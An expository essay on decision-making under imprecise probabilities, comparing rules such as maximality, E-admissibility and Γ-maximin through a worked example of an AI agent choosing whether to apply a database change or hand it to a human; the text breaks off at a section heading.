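# How an AI agent should choose actions when its beliefs about harm are sets

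## What does it mean for an agent's beliefs about harm to be a set?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know how its actions will turn out. Its standard rule, expected utility, requires a single number as the probability of each way the world might be. Imprecise probability is a family of theories that let a set of probabilities represent what the agent believes. George Boole denied in the 1850s that any numerical standard could capture the strength of an expectation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) recounts. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley later built formal theories on that doubt.

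AI agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf, face this problem whenever an action could do harm and nobody can justify a single probability for that harm. Researchers have begun to apply the idea of imprecise beliefs to language models, which most of these agents are built on. Yang (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, uses prompts to elicit a model's uncertainty over possible answers and, separately, its uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) builds on the same tradition of representing uncertainty with a set of plausible distributions instead of one selected mixture.

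### Expected utility and a database change

A *state* is a way the world might be. An *action* is something the agent can do, and a *payoff* is a number for how good the result is when a given action meets a given state. If $p(\omega)$ is the probability of state $\omega$ and $f(\omega)$ is the payoff of an action in that state, the action's expected utility is

$$E_p(f) = \sum_{\omega} p(\omega) f(\omega).$$

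Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, considers a bet that gains 50 dollars if it rains and loses 4 dollars otherwise. If the agent's probability for rain is 20%, the expected gain is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 4 = 6.8 dollars. Refusing is worth 0, so the agent accepts.

Harm is modeled as a loss, which is a low or negative payoff attached to an outcome. Some definitions of harm are counterfactual, meaning they compare the outcome with what would otherwise have happened. Using one of these definitions changes the payoffs but not the decision rules.

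Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's database and has a change ready to apply. The change is either sound or faulty, and $p$ is the probability that it is faulty. The agent can run the change now, run part of it, run it in stages, run it in slower stages, or hand the matter to a human. Its evidence supports only the claim that $p$ lies between 0.05 and 0.40.

| Action | Payoff if sound | Payoff if faulty | Expected value | Lowest | Highest |
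|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run now | 10 | −30 | 10 − 40p | −6 | 8 |
| Partial run | 7 | −13 | 7 − 20p | −1 | 6 |
| Staged run | 6 | −2 | 6 − 8p | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Slow staged run | 4 | 0 | 4 − 4p | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Hand to a human | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The choice is easy when the agent has a single value of $p$. At $p$ = 0.10, running now is worth 6 and the staged run is worth 5.2, so the agent should run the change now. At $p$ = 0.25, running now is worth 0 and the staged run is worth 4. Running now is best below 0.125, the staged run is best between 0.125 and 0.375, and handing over is best above 0.375. The agent's range includes part of each interval, so no single action is best across the whole range.

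Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, finds the same thing with a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%. The best of his six bets changes when the probability of heads reaches 2/5, and again at 2/3. To maximise expected utility, an agent must first pick a single probability, a choice Troffaes calls "necessarily arbitrary". His setting assumes that the agent's action doesn't affect which state holds, just as running the change in the database example doesn't affect whether it is faulty.

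### An interval, a credal set and a prediction set

The range from 0.05 to 0.40 is an interval for the probability of one event. A *credal set* is richer because it contains whole probability distributions, each of which assigns a probability to every state. Levi coined the term, and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen calls the same thing a representor. People often picture it as a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion and the committee as a whole represents the agent.

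The distinction makes no difference with only two states, because the probability of a sound change is 1 − $p$ and the interval fixes the entire set. It does matter with three states. For example, a faulty change might either cause an error that the agent can undo or permanently destroy data. Destruction might account for at most a tenth of faults in one credal set and at least nine tenths in another. Both sets give 0.05 to 0.40 for the chance of a fault, but they imply very different expected losses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a coin of unknown bias. Heads and tails each get the interval from 0 to 1, but the two intervals omit the fact that the probabilities always sum to one.

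A credal set also distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) represents randomness within each distribution and ignorance by the extent of the set. For example, an agent certain that a coin is fair has a set containing only one distribution, but it still cannot predict the toss.

A *prediction set* contains outcomes without probabilities. For the database change it would be {sound}, {faulty} or {sound, faulty}. Its guarantee applies to the method that produces it. Conformal prediction, the best-known such method, uses a predictor's errors on past cases to build sets that contain the true outcome with a stated frequency, say 90%. The set {sound, faulty} does not mean that the two outcomes are equally likely, and {sound} does not mean that $p$ is zero. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) uses credal sets to study the uncertainty in conformal predictions,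 but connecting a prediction set to a credal set takes a construction, because neither can be read directly off the other.

### Lower and upper expectation

If the agent's beliefs form a credal set $\mathcal{M}$, each action has an expected value under every distribution in it. The *lower expectation* is the smallest of these values and the *upper expectation* is the largest:

$$\underline{E}(f) = \inf_{p \in \mathcal{M}} E_p(f), \qquad \overline{E}(f) = \sup_{p \in \mathcal{M}} E_p(f).$$

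For two states the calculation is short. Expected value changes in a straight line as $p$ changes, so its extremes lie at the ends of the interval. For an action that pays $a$ if the change is sound and $b$ if it is faulty,

$$\underline{E}(f) = \min\{0.95a + 0.05b,\; 0.60a + 0.40b\},$$

and the upper expectation is the maximum of the same two numbers. Running now gives 9.5 − 1.5 = 8 at one end and 6 − 12 = −6 at the other, which are the figures in the table. With more states, and a credal set that the agent describes by finitely many linear constraints, finding the two numbers is a linear program, a routine kind of optimisation problem.

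Walley interprets the lower expectation as the most an agent would pay for a gamble before learning the state, so the database agent would pay up to 2.8 units for the right to make the staged run. The upper expectation is the least it would accept to sell that right, which is 5.6 units. A precise agent, whose beliefs are a single distribution, has the same buying and selling price.

Most authors also assume that the credal set is convex, meaning it includes every mixture of its members. Adding these mixtures never changes a lower or upper expectation, so *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) treats two sets as the same belief if adding their mixtures makes them identical.

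### Why an agent might hold a set

The database agent could have arrived at its range in several ways. It may have seen only a few earlier changes. It may have two theories of why changes fail that both fit the logs, where $p$ is 0.05 under one and 0.40 under the other. Or two engineers it has equal reason to trust may have given it those two figures.

The philosopher James Joyce, the best-known recent defender of set-valued belief, argues that in such cases the set is more than a convenience, because unspecific evidence calls for unspecific belief. The standard example comes from Elga, who rejects this view because he thinks it lets an agent turn down a sure gain spread over two bets. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag, and the agent must judge how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. The evidence does not single out 54%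 or any other number, and more computing power would not change that.

Someone who has watched a fair coin land a hundred times should give heads a probability of about one half. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias might also say one half, by symmetry, and a single number cannot show the difference between the two. An agent that spreads its belief evenly over all possible biases must also hold that the chance of fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses is exactly 17/101, which is 1/606 more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce asks whether knowing nothing about a coin could justify preferring a bet on fewer than 17 heads to a bet on rolling a one.

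Precise agents can distinguish the coins by how much their beliefs would change after another toss. A belief based on a hundred tosses would barely change, while one based on symmetry would change a lot. This accounts for the difference in how the agent learns, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to prefer a bet on the well-tested coin now, as many people do.

Daniel Ellsberg turned that preference into a puzzle in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the reverse, so no single distribution fits both. A set of distributions can fit both, because red has probability 1/3 and "blue or yellow" has 2/3, while blue could be anything from 0 to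 2/3, and a cautious agent picks the known odds each time. The pattern is weaker evidence about rationality than it looks. Some experiments find it less common than its reputation suggests, and Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain it as a habit of suspecting that whoever offers a bet has rigged it.

For an agent that handles risk, the stronger reason to use a set of probabilities may be that it doesn't know how events are connected. Suppose two safeguards each fail with probability 0.1 and the agent knows nothing about whether they fail together. The chance that both fail could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. The familiar answer of 0.01 assumes the failures are independent, which the agent has no evidence for.

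Averaging conflicting experts smuggles in assumptions too. Let one expert give two faults a probability of 1/3 each and another give them 2/3 each, and let both experts regard the faults as independent. The average gives each fault 1/2, but it gives the pair 5/18 where independence would require 1/4. The one thing on which the experts agreed has gone. (The same arithmetic is an awkward fact for those who want credal sets to include all mixtures.)

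### Would a second layer of probabilities restore precision?

One reply is that the agent should put probabilities on the members of its set. If $\mu(p)$ is the weight on distribution $p$, the agent can average the distributions, $p^*(X) = \sum_p \mu(p)\,p(X)$, and maximise expected utility using $p^*$. Spreading weight evenly from 0.05 to 0.40 gives the database agent a probability of 0.225. The staged run is then worth 4.2 and the next best action 3.1, which seems to settle the choice in favour of the staged run.

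But "evenly" depends on how the agent describes its ignorance. A fault probability between 0.05 and 0.40 is the same as one fault in every $N$ changes, with $N$ between 2.5 and 20. If the agent spreads the weight evenly over $N$ instead, the average probability falls to about 0.119. Running now is then worth about 5.2 and the staged run about 5.0, so the agent should run the change at once. An even spread over a quantity is an uneven spread over its inverse, and Jake Chandler has pressed this difficulty against precise accounts of suspended judgement in general. If the agent has real grounds for its weights, such as a track record for each of its two theories, it should use them. Without such grounds, the second layer still depends on an arbitrary choice, which is now harder to see.

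Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that the charge of arbitrariness made against precise beliefs also applies to intervals. If no evidence can justify 0.5 over a neighbouring number, what could justify the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 over one that ends at 0.80001? Using the full interval from 0 to 1 would make nearly every belief maximally vague. The beliefs would also stay vague, because an agent that begins with the full interval for a hypothesis generally still has it after updating every member of its set on new evidence. A defender of intervals could instead replace the sharp endpoints with weights that are lower for more extreme probabilities. Carr replies that these weights are the agent's degrees of belief about which probabilities the evidence supports. On her view, the agent has precise beliefs and is unsure whether they are the rational ones.

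Carr's point about the ends is good, and it applies to the database agent. If the upper end moves from 0.40 to 0.37, handing over is no longer best at any value of $p$ in the set. Still, her alternative gives a designer little guidance. Carr says that it does not and should not tell the agent which precise probability to adopt, but an agent that maximises expected utility cannot act without one.

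Defenders of sets also reply that if the averaged probability $p^*$ drives the decision, the agent behaves exactly like any other precise agent and cannot make Ellsberg's choices. If the weights are used in some other way, the theory departs from expected utility as much as credal sets do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a practical reason for the agent to stop at sets and not go on to sets of sets, which is that a model of belief needs only as much detail as its use demands. For example, the moon has to be included when predicting the tides but can be ignored when computing the path of a cannonball.

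Another objection concerns how forecasts are scored. A strictly proper scoring rule rewards forecasters after the event so that only an honest report maximises their expected score. Such rules exist for single probabilities, but Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no real-valued rule of this kind exists for sets. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use a slightly more general version of the theorem against Joyce, who wants beliefs to be sets and to be judged by their accuracy.

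Singh and colleagues attribute the problem to indecision. A forecaster with a credal set often cannot rank two possible reports, for the same reason that the database agent cannot rank its actions. In their solution, the person who will use the forecast announces a probability distribution over ways of resolving the set, such as averaging or taking the worst case, and the score depends on a random draw from that distribution. Honest reporting is then the best policy again, because the forecaster does not know in advance which way will be drawn and so cannot adjust the report to suit it. This answers much of the objection, but it also means that nobody can score a set-valued forecast without first taking a position on how to make decisions with one.

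### Three tests for a decision rule

An agent with a credal set can use any of several rules to choose an action, and these rules give different answers about the database change. A rule causes paralysis if it fails to guide the agent because it permits, or forbids, nearly every action. A rule is exploitable if someone can offer the agent a series of trades, each permitted by the rule, that together are certain to leave the agent worse off. A rule is dynamically inconsistent if it selects a plan at the start and later requires the agent to abandon it, though nothing unforeseen has happened.

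## Which rules only rule actions out?

Some decision rules rank every action and identify the best one, while others only eliminate actions that fail a test. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, sorts the methods he reviews by this difference. Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility all work by elimination. If several actions remain, the rule does not recommend each of them. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, interpret the remaining actions as ones the agent has too little information to choose between.

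### Three tests an action can fail

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of available actions and $\mathcal{M}$ the credal set. *Interval dominance* drops an action if its upper expectation is below another action's lower expectation. The permitted actions are

$$\Big\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \overline{E}(f) \ge \max_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \underline{E}(g) \Big\}.$$

In the database example, handing over has the highest lower expectation, 3. No action has an upper expectation below 3, so interval dominance keeps all five.

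*Maximality* drops an action if some single alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution in the credal set. It permits

$$\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{F} \text{ there is a } p \in \mathcal{M} \text{ with } E_p(f) \ge E_p(g) \}.$$

Maximality is usually credited to the economist Amartya Sen and Peter Walley, although *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) traces it to Robert Aumann's work in 1962. The staged run is worth 2 − 4$p$ more than the slow staged run, a difference of 1.8 at $p$ = 0.05 and 0.4 at $p$ = 0.40. Maximality therefore drops the slow staged run and keeps the other four actions.

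*E-admissibility*, which I. J. Good proposed in 1952 and Isaac Levi developed from the 1970s, keeps an action only if it is best under at least one distribution:

$$\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \text{there is a } p \in \mathcal{M} \text{ with } E_p(f) \ge E_p(g) \text{ for every } g \in \mathcal{F} \}.$$

Running now, the staged run and handing over are the only actions that are best at some point in the agent's range, so E-admissibility rules out the partial run as well as the slow staged run.

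The permitted sets always nest in this way. If an action is best under some distribution, no alternative beats it under that distribution, so none beats it under every distribution. Every E-admissible action is therefore maximal. If an alternative's lowest expected value were above an action's highest, the alternative would beat that action under every distribution, and the action would not be maximal. So every maximal action also survives interval dominance.

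The three E-admissible actions are not tied. A small bonus for one action would break a tie, but raising the payoff of handing over from 3 to 3.1 leaves all three E-admissible, because running now is still best at low $p$ and the staged run is still best in the middle.

### Overlapping intervals can hide a safer action

Suppose action A causes harm with probability $p$ and action B with probability $p + 0.02$, where $p$ again lies between 0.05 and 0.40. Harm lowers an action's value by 100 units, and the actions are otherwise alike. A's expected value then lies between −40 and −5, and B's between −42 and −7. These intervals overlap almost completely, so interval dominance keeps both actions, even though A's expected value is 2 units higher under every distribution.

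Interval dominance goes wrong because it compares A at $p$ = 0.40 with B at $p$ = 0.05, and $p$ cannot have both values. Maximality uses the same $p$ for both actions. In symbols,

$$\underline{E}(f) - \overline{E}(g) \;\le\; \underline{E}(f - g).$$

Interval dominance drops $g$ in favour of $f$ only if the left side is positive, while maximality does so if the right side is positive. For A and B, the left side is −33 and the right side is 2.

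A designer who stores only a range of expected harm for each action therefore discards the information the agent needs to apply maximality. Sometimes only the ranges are available. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* uses interval dominance because it requires only bounds on each candidate answer. The model commits to an answer if only one remains and otherwise presents all that remain. Some of those may, like B, be worse than another candidate under every distribution.

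### Why the partial run survives maximality

The partial run is worth more than running now if $p$ is above 0.15, more than the staged run if $p$ is below about 0.083, and more than handing over if $p$ is below 0.20. No single alternative beats it across the whole range of $p$, so maximality keeps it. But it is not the best action at any value of $p$, because $p$ would have to be both above 0.15 and below 0.083.

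The two formulas differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is". Maximality lets the agent defend an action against each rival with a different distribution, while E-admissibility requires one distribution that works against all of them.

Carranza Alarcón and Destercke (2022), in *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities*, give a similar case from classification. A system must choose two yes-or-no labels, which makes four possible answers: 00, 01, 10 and 11. It has four candidate distributions over them. The answer 01 is not the most probable under any of the four, but for each other answer, at least one distribution makes 01 more probable than that answer. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke conclude that 01 is maximal and not E-admissible. This is right only if the set contains only those four distributions. An even mixture of the first and the fourth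 gives every answer a probability of 0.25, so if the set includes that mixture, 01 ties for best and is E-admissible.

Adding mixtures of distributions to a credal set never changes what interval dominance or maximality permits, but it can change what E-admissibility permits. Troffaes's lecture slides, *Decision making under severe uncertainty & applications in classification and risk analysis*, give an example in which a manager can buy machinery, use overtime or do nothing, and the probability that demand will rise is between 0.5 and 0.8. Doing nothing is best at 0.5 and buying machinery is best at 0.8, but overtime is best at 0.65, so checking only the two endpoints would miss it.

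The database agent would make the same mistake if it checked only 0.05 and 0.40. It would permit running now and handing over but rule out the staged run, which is best only between those values. But if the agent's range comes from two rival theories of why changes fail, and its credal set contains the theories without their mixtures, E-admissibility itself rules out the staged run and permits only the other two actions. That is hard to accept, because the staged run falls short of the best action by 2.4 units under one theory and by only 0.2 under the other. A designer who adopts E-admissibility should decide deliberately whether the set includes mixtures.

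### What randomising changes

If the agent's options include random draws between actions, maximality rules out the partial run as well. Suppose the agent runs the change now with probability 30% and makes the staged run with probability 70%. Its expected payoff is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2 if the change is sound and 0.3 × (−30) + 0.7 × (−2) = −10.4 if it is faulty. The partial run's payoffs are 7 and −13, so the random draw is better whatever $p$ is. The same is true of any draw that gives running now a probability between about 25% and 39%. Troffaes finds an action with the same weakness in his coin example.

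An E-admissible action never has this weakness. It is best under some $p$, so no alternative is worth more under that $p$. The value of a mixture of alternatives is an average of their values, so no mixture is worth more under that $p$ either.

This gives half of a general result, which is that maximality and E-admissibility agree once every mixture of actions is available. For the other half, suppose an action is not best under any distribution in the credal set, so E-admissibility rules it out. Then for each distribution, some other option does better, though which one may depend on the distribution. By the minimax theorem from game theory, there is also a single mixture that does better than the original action under every distribution in the set, so maximality rules the action out too.

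The argument requires a credal set that includes its mixtures and its endpoints. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, shows that comparing actions in pairs has limits even if the agent can mix them freely. Suppose the database agent knows only that $p$ is at least 0.05 and strictly below 0.375. The staged run then beats handing over at every possible $p$, but the margin shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 0.375. Programs usually test maximality by checking whether the lower expectation of the difference in utility is positive. Here it is zero, so the program fails to rule out handing over, even though that action is best under no distribution in the set. Adding mixtures of actions does not fix this.

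A company might reasonably refuse to let an agent decide at random whether to run a risky change on its database. If it refuses, the two rules still give different results for the partial run.

### Pairwise comparison or best under some belief?

Walley's reading of lower expectations as buying prices favours maximality. On this reading, the agent prefers one action to another if it would pay a small amount to swap. Under maximality, it can name an action it prefers to each one it rejects. An agent that rejects the partial run under E-admissibility cannot. It knows that running now is better than the partial run if $p$ is below 0.15, and that the staged run is better if $p$ is above 0.083. These ranges cover every possible value of $p$, so at least one of the two alternatives is always better, but the agent cannot say which.

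Levi did not consider this a defect. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, he argues that binary comparisons cannot always settle a choice, and he illustrates this with the difference between an action that is second worst and one that is not. The partial run fits his argument because the agent can defend it against any single alternative, but no belief the agent regards as open would lead it to choose the partial run from the full list.

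De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, identifies the conditions that separate maximality from E-admissibility. He starts from conditions that both rules satisfy. Adding the condition that an agent's choices between pairs determine what it permits from any longer list gives maximality. E-admissibility results from instead adding a condition he calls mixingness, which implies that putting mixtures of the listed actions on the list never leads the agent to reject a listed action it would otherwise have kept. An agent that satisfies both added conditions must maximise expected utility with a single distribution.

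Anyone who uses credal sets therefore has to give up one of the two conditions. An agent that uses E-admissibility permits the partial run when the only alternative is any one of the other four actions, but forbids it when all five are available. An agent that uses maximality permits the partial run when all five are available, but forbids it when a lottery over two of those actions is added.

The rules also differ in which instructions they can reproduce. Decadt and colleagues start from a person's rejections and work back to the credal set. Suppose an engineer tells the agent to run the change now or call her, but never to stage it when both alternatives are available. E-admissibility can reproduce this instruction with a credal set in two separate pieces, one with $p$ below 0.125 and the other with $p$ above 0.375. Their method allows such a set. Maximality cannot reproduce her instruction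 with that set, because neither running now nor calling her is better than staging for every value of $p$ in it.

On balance, the case for E-admissibility is stronger. Its reason for dropping the partial run does not depend on knowing $p$, and anyone who still wants the partial run would do better with a random draw, if one is allowed. But the gain is modest, because here E-admissibility removes one action and leaves the agent with three very different ones.

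### Weirich's defence of the permissive principle

The philosopher Paul Weirich thinks that rationality does not require the agent to go further and drop some of those three. In *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* (2021), he represents an agent by a set of pairs, each with a probability assignment and a utility assignment. His principle permits any act that maximises expected utility under at least one pair in the set. This extends E-admissibility to cases where utilities are imprecise as well.

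The obvious objection is that the principle lets the agent run the change now when the chance of a fault could be as high as 0.40. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin designed a decision procedure outside expected utility theory, partly to deal with the risk of acting on unreliable probabilities. Weirich (2001) replies in *Risk's place in decision rules* that Good's older procedure is adequate if the description of each outcome includes the risk the agent took to reach it.

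In the database example, if the company dislikes having its data exposed on thin evidence, that dislike belongs in the payoffs. Suppose it lowers the payoff of running now by 3 units. The payoff is then 7 if the change is sound and −33 if it is faulty. Running now is no longer best at any $p$ in the range, so it is ruled out without a new rule. But if the penalty doesn't apply to the partial run, the partial run is now best for $p$ below 0.083 and becomes permissible instead.

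Weirich's claim that nothing supports a stricter requirement depends on this assumption about outcomes. It also applies to idealised agents, who know their own minds, reflect without effort and face a finite number of relevant options. A working AI agent has payoffs that somebody wrote down, often without any penalty for thin evidence. Choosing the size of that penalty can be as arbitrary as choosing a value of $p$. Weirich's argument shows that an agent can be both cautious and permissive, but not that a given agent's payoffs already include the caution. Critics complain that the principle permits too much when the payoffs leave out that caution.

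### What each rule costs to compute

The agent can do all this by hand when there are two states, but with more states it must solve linear programs. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2019) counts how many it must solve for $k$ actions.

| Rule | Linear programs | With five actions |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | 2k − 1 | 9 |
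| Maximality, every pair | k(k − 1) | 20 |
| Maximality, actions sorted first | from k − 1 to k(k − 1)/2 | 4 to 10 |
| E-admissibility | k, each larger | 5 |

The agent can first sort the actions by expected value under any one distribution in its credal set. The top action is best under that distribution, so it is E-admissible and therefore maximal. A lower-ranked action does not beat a higher-ranked one under that distribution, so it cannot beat it under every distribution in the set. The agent therefore only needs to check whether higher-ranked actions beat lower-ranked ones, which halves the number of comparisons.

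Interval dominance takes little computation and never removes a maximal action, so Troffaes suggested running it first as a filter. When Nakharutai and colleagues tested this on randomly generated problems, the filter sped up only one of the three algorithms they compared. Their own sorted algorithm, without the filter, was the fastest in every scenario.

Comparing actions is hardest when each one combines many smaller choices. With $m$ yes-or-no choices there are $2^m$ actions, so twenty choices give about a million actions and more than 500 billion pairs. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke avoid listing them all in one special case, where the loss is the number of labels the system gets wrong. An agent that chooses among long plans would need its problem to have some similar structure.

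### Smaller credal sets never permit more

If the agent removes distributions from its credal set, each of the three rules permits the same actions as before or fewer. Maximality rules out an action when another beats it under every distribution in the set, and the other action still beats it under every distribution in a smaller set. Singh and colleagues prove this step as a lemma for their work on forecasts. Under interval dominance, removing distributions cannot lower an action's lower expectation or raise its upper expectation, so any action already ruled out stays ruled out. Under E-admissibility, an action that is best under some distribution in the smaller set was already permitted, because the larger set contains the same distribution.

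| Range for p | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.40 | all five | all but slow staged run | run now, staged run, hand over |
| 0.05 to 0.30 | all but hand over | run now, partial run, staged run | run now, staged run |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | run now, partial run, staged run | staged run | staged run |

The property applies when the agent deletes distributions from its set. It does not guarantee that new evidence will narrow the agent's choices, because learning also changes each distribution the agent keeps.

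The database agent might need to know the value of a test that could bring its range down to 0.15 to 0.30. A precise agent can calculate this value as the expected gain from choosing after the test instead of before it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) points out that interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility do not yield a single value until someone adds a convention for selecting among the permitted actions.

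## Which rules always name an action, and how cautious are they?

The strictest elimination rule, E-admissibility, left the database agent with three actions: running the change now, staging it and handing it to a human. Other rules give every action a single score, and the agent takes the action with the best score, so only an exact tie leaves it undecided. To produce a score, a rule must combine the credal set with a separate attitude towards not knowing the probability.

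### Scoring the five actions

*Γ-maximin* picks the action with the highest lower expectation. Γ is statisticians' symbol for the set of distributions, and economists call the rule maxmin expected utility. Troffaes compares it to a game in which nature chooses the distribution that is worst for the agent. For the database change, that distribution is $p$ = 0.40, where the staged run is worth 2.8 and handing over is worth 3, so the agent hands over. *Γ-maximax* picks the action with the highest upper expectation. Running now has the highest, 8 at $p$ = 0.05, so the agent runs the change now.

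The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951. The *Hurwicz rule* ranks actions by

$$H_\alpha(f) = \alpha\,\underline{E}(f) + (1-\alpha)\,\overline{E}(f),$$

where $\alpha$, the pessimism index, is a fixed number from 0 to 1. Running now scores 8 − 14$\alpha$, the staged run scores 5.6 − 2.8$\alpha$ and handing over scores 3. The agent therefore runs the change if $\alpha$ is below about 0.21, hands over if it is above about 0.93, and stages the change for anything between. Denœux reports a suggestion by Thomas Strat that $\alpha$ is the agent's probability that the uncertainty will turn out badly. On that reading, the database agent would have to be more than 93% sure of bad luck before it called a human.

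The *midpoint rule* is the Hurwicz rule with $\alpha$ = 0.5. With two states, it gives the same ranking as expected utility at the middle of the range, so the staged run comes first, as it did when the agent spread its weight evenly over $p$. With more states, the midpoints may not form a probability distribution. For example, an agent that knows nothing about which of three outcomes will happen gives each a probability interval from 0 to 1, and the three midpoints add up to 1.5. Elga considers the midpoint rule and rejects it.

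*Minimax regret* picks the action whose largest shortfall from the best available action is smallest. The largest shortfall is

$$R(f) = \sup_{p \in \mathcal{M}} \Big( \max_{g} E_p(g) - E_p(f) \Big) = \max_{g} \overline{E}(g - f).$$

The staged run's shortfall is 2.4 at $p$ = 0.05 and 0.2 at $p$ = 0.40. When there are two states and a range of probabilities, an action's shortfall is always largest at one end of the range, so checking these two values is enough.

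| Action | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Midpoint | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run now | −6 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Partial run | −1 | 6 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Staged run | 2.8 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Slow staged run | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Hand to a human | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Leonard Savage introduced minimax regret in 1951 for agents with no probabilities, and he measured the shortfall in each state instead of under each distribution. His version also favours the staged run here, whose largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for handing over.

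These rules take little computation. In *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and Interval Dominance*, Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2021) solve one linear program per action for Γ-maximin or Γ-maximax, which makes five for the database agent. They save time by dropping an action once it can no longer win, but the gain disappears when the credal set has many more constraints than there are actions and outcomes. Minimax regret compares actions in pairs, so the obvious method takes twenty linear programs.

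These rules name an action even when the agent knows nothing about $p$. If $p$ could be anything from 0 to 1, Γ-maximin would still select handing over, the only action that yields 3 in both states. Better information can also make the agent switch actions. If the range shrinks to 0.05 to 0.30, the Γ-maximin agent takes the staged run instead of handing over. Under the elimination rules, by contrast, deleting distributions from the agent's set can only shorten the list of permitted actions.

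### The axiom that Ellsberg's choices break

Among these rules, Γ-maximin has the best-known justification. It starts from another of Ellsberg's problems, which has two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red, and urn B holds black and red balls in unknown proportion. A person chooses an urn and wins 100 dollars for correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn from it. People are typically indifferent between the colours in either urn but prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability distribution fits these preferences, because indifference between the colours in urn B means each has a probability of one half, the same as in urn A.

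Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggest that the person has too little information about urn B to form one probability, considers a set of them and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility. To justify this as a general rule, they look for the axiom of expected utility that Ellsberg's choices violate. It is *independence*. If an agent prefers action $f$ to action $g$, it must also prefer a lottery between $f$ and any third action $h$ to the same lottery between $g$ and $h$:

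$$f \succ g \iff \lambda f + (1-\lambda)h \succ \lambda g + (1-\lambda)h, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1.$$

The person values the bets on black and red from urn B equally. Independence implies that replacing black with red in an even lottery between these bets doesn't change its value, so the lottery is worth the same as the bet on red. But the lottery wins with probability one half whichever ball is drawn, just as a bet on urn A does. Under independence, the person must therefore value a bet on urn B as highly as a bet on urn A.

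The lottery is more attractive than either bet because each bet offsets the other's losses. Gilboa and Schmeidler's weaker axiom, *certainty-independence*, requires independence only when $h$ has the same value in every state, so that no such hedging can occur. In the database example, handing over is such an action because its value is 3 whether the change is sound or faulty. Mixing it into two other actions reduces the uncertainty of both by the same proportion, so the agent has no reason to reverse its preference between them.

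Gilboa and Schmeidler add an axiom of *uncertainty aversion*, which requires an agent that values two actions equally to value a lottery between them at least as highly. They also keep the expected utility axioms that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that the agent never prefers an action that is worse in every state. In 1989 they proved that an agent satisfies all the axioms if and only if it ranks actions by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of distributions. Unless the agent is indifferent between all actions, only one such set fits its preferences.

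### How much caution do the urns support?

Ellsberg's choices alone justify a rule less cautious than Γ-maximin. In his three-colour urn, a bet on red wins with probability 1/3, and a bet on blue with a probability between 0 and 2/3. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, point out that the midpoint of that range is also 1/3, yet people prefer red. The midpoint rule would leave an agent indifferent between the two bets. A Hurwicz agent scores the bet on blue at (1 − $\alpha$) × 2/3, which is below 1/3 whenever $\alpha$ is above one half, so it then prefers red. The other pair of bets in that problem gives the same threshold.

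A pessimism index above one half therefore reproduces Ellsberg's choices, and the database agent stages its change at any index from there up to 0.93. The common reaction to the urns alone gives no reason to call a human over a difference of 0.2 at the bad end of the range. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) held that a simple decision rule could describe the reaction to the urns, and proposed models that drew on Hurwicz's work.

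Minimax regret does not reproduce the choices. A bet on red falls short of the better bet by 1/3 if all sixty uncertain balls are blue, and a bet on blue falls short by 1/3 if none of them are, so the two bets tie. The staged run succeeds under minimax regret because the rule balances missed gains against losses, not because it penalizes unknown probabilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Katie Steele, says the urns can be used to defend any of these rules only if the agent's beliefs are themselves unspecific. If the agent has a definite probability but cannot tell exactly what it is, its choices should match some single distribution in the set, and no single distribution matches the choices in Ellsberg's urn problem.

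### A gamble that no probability favours

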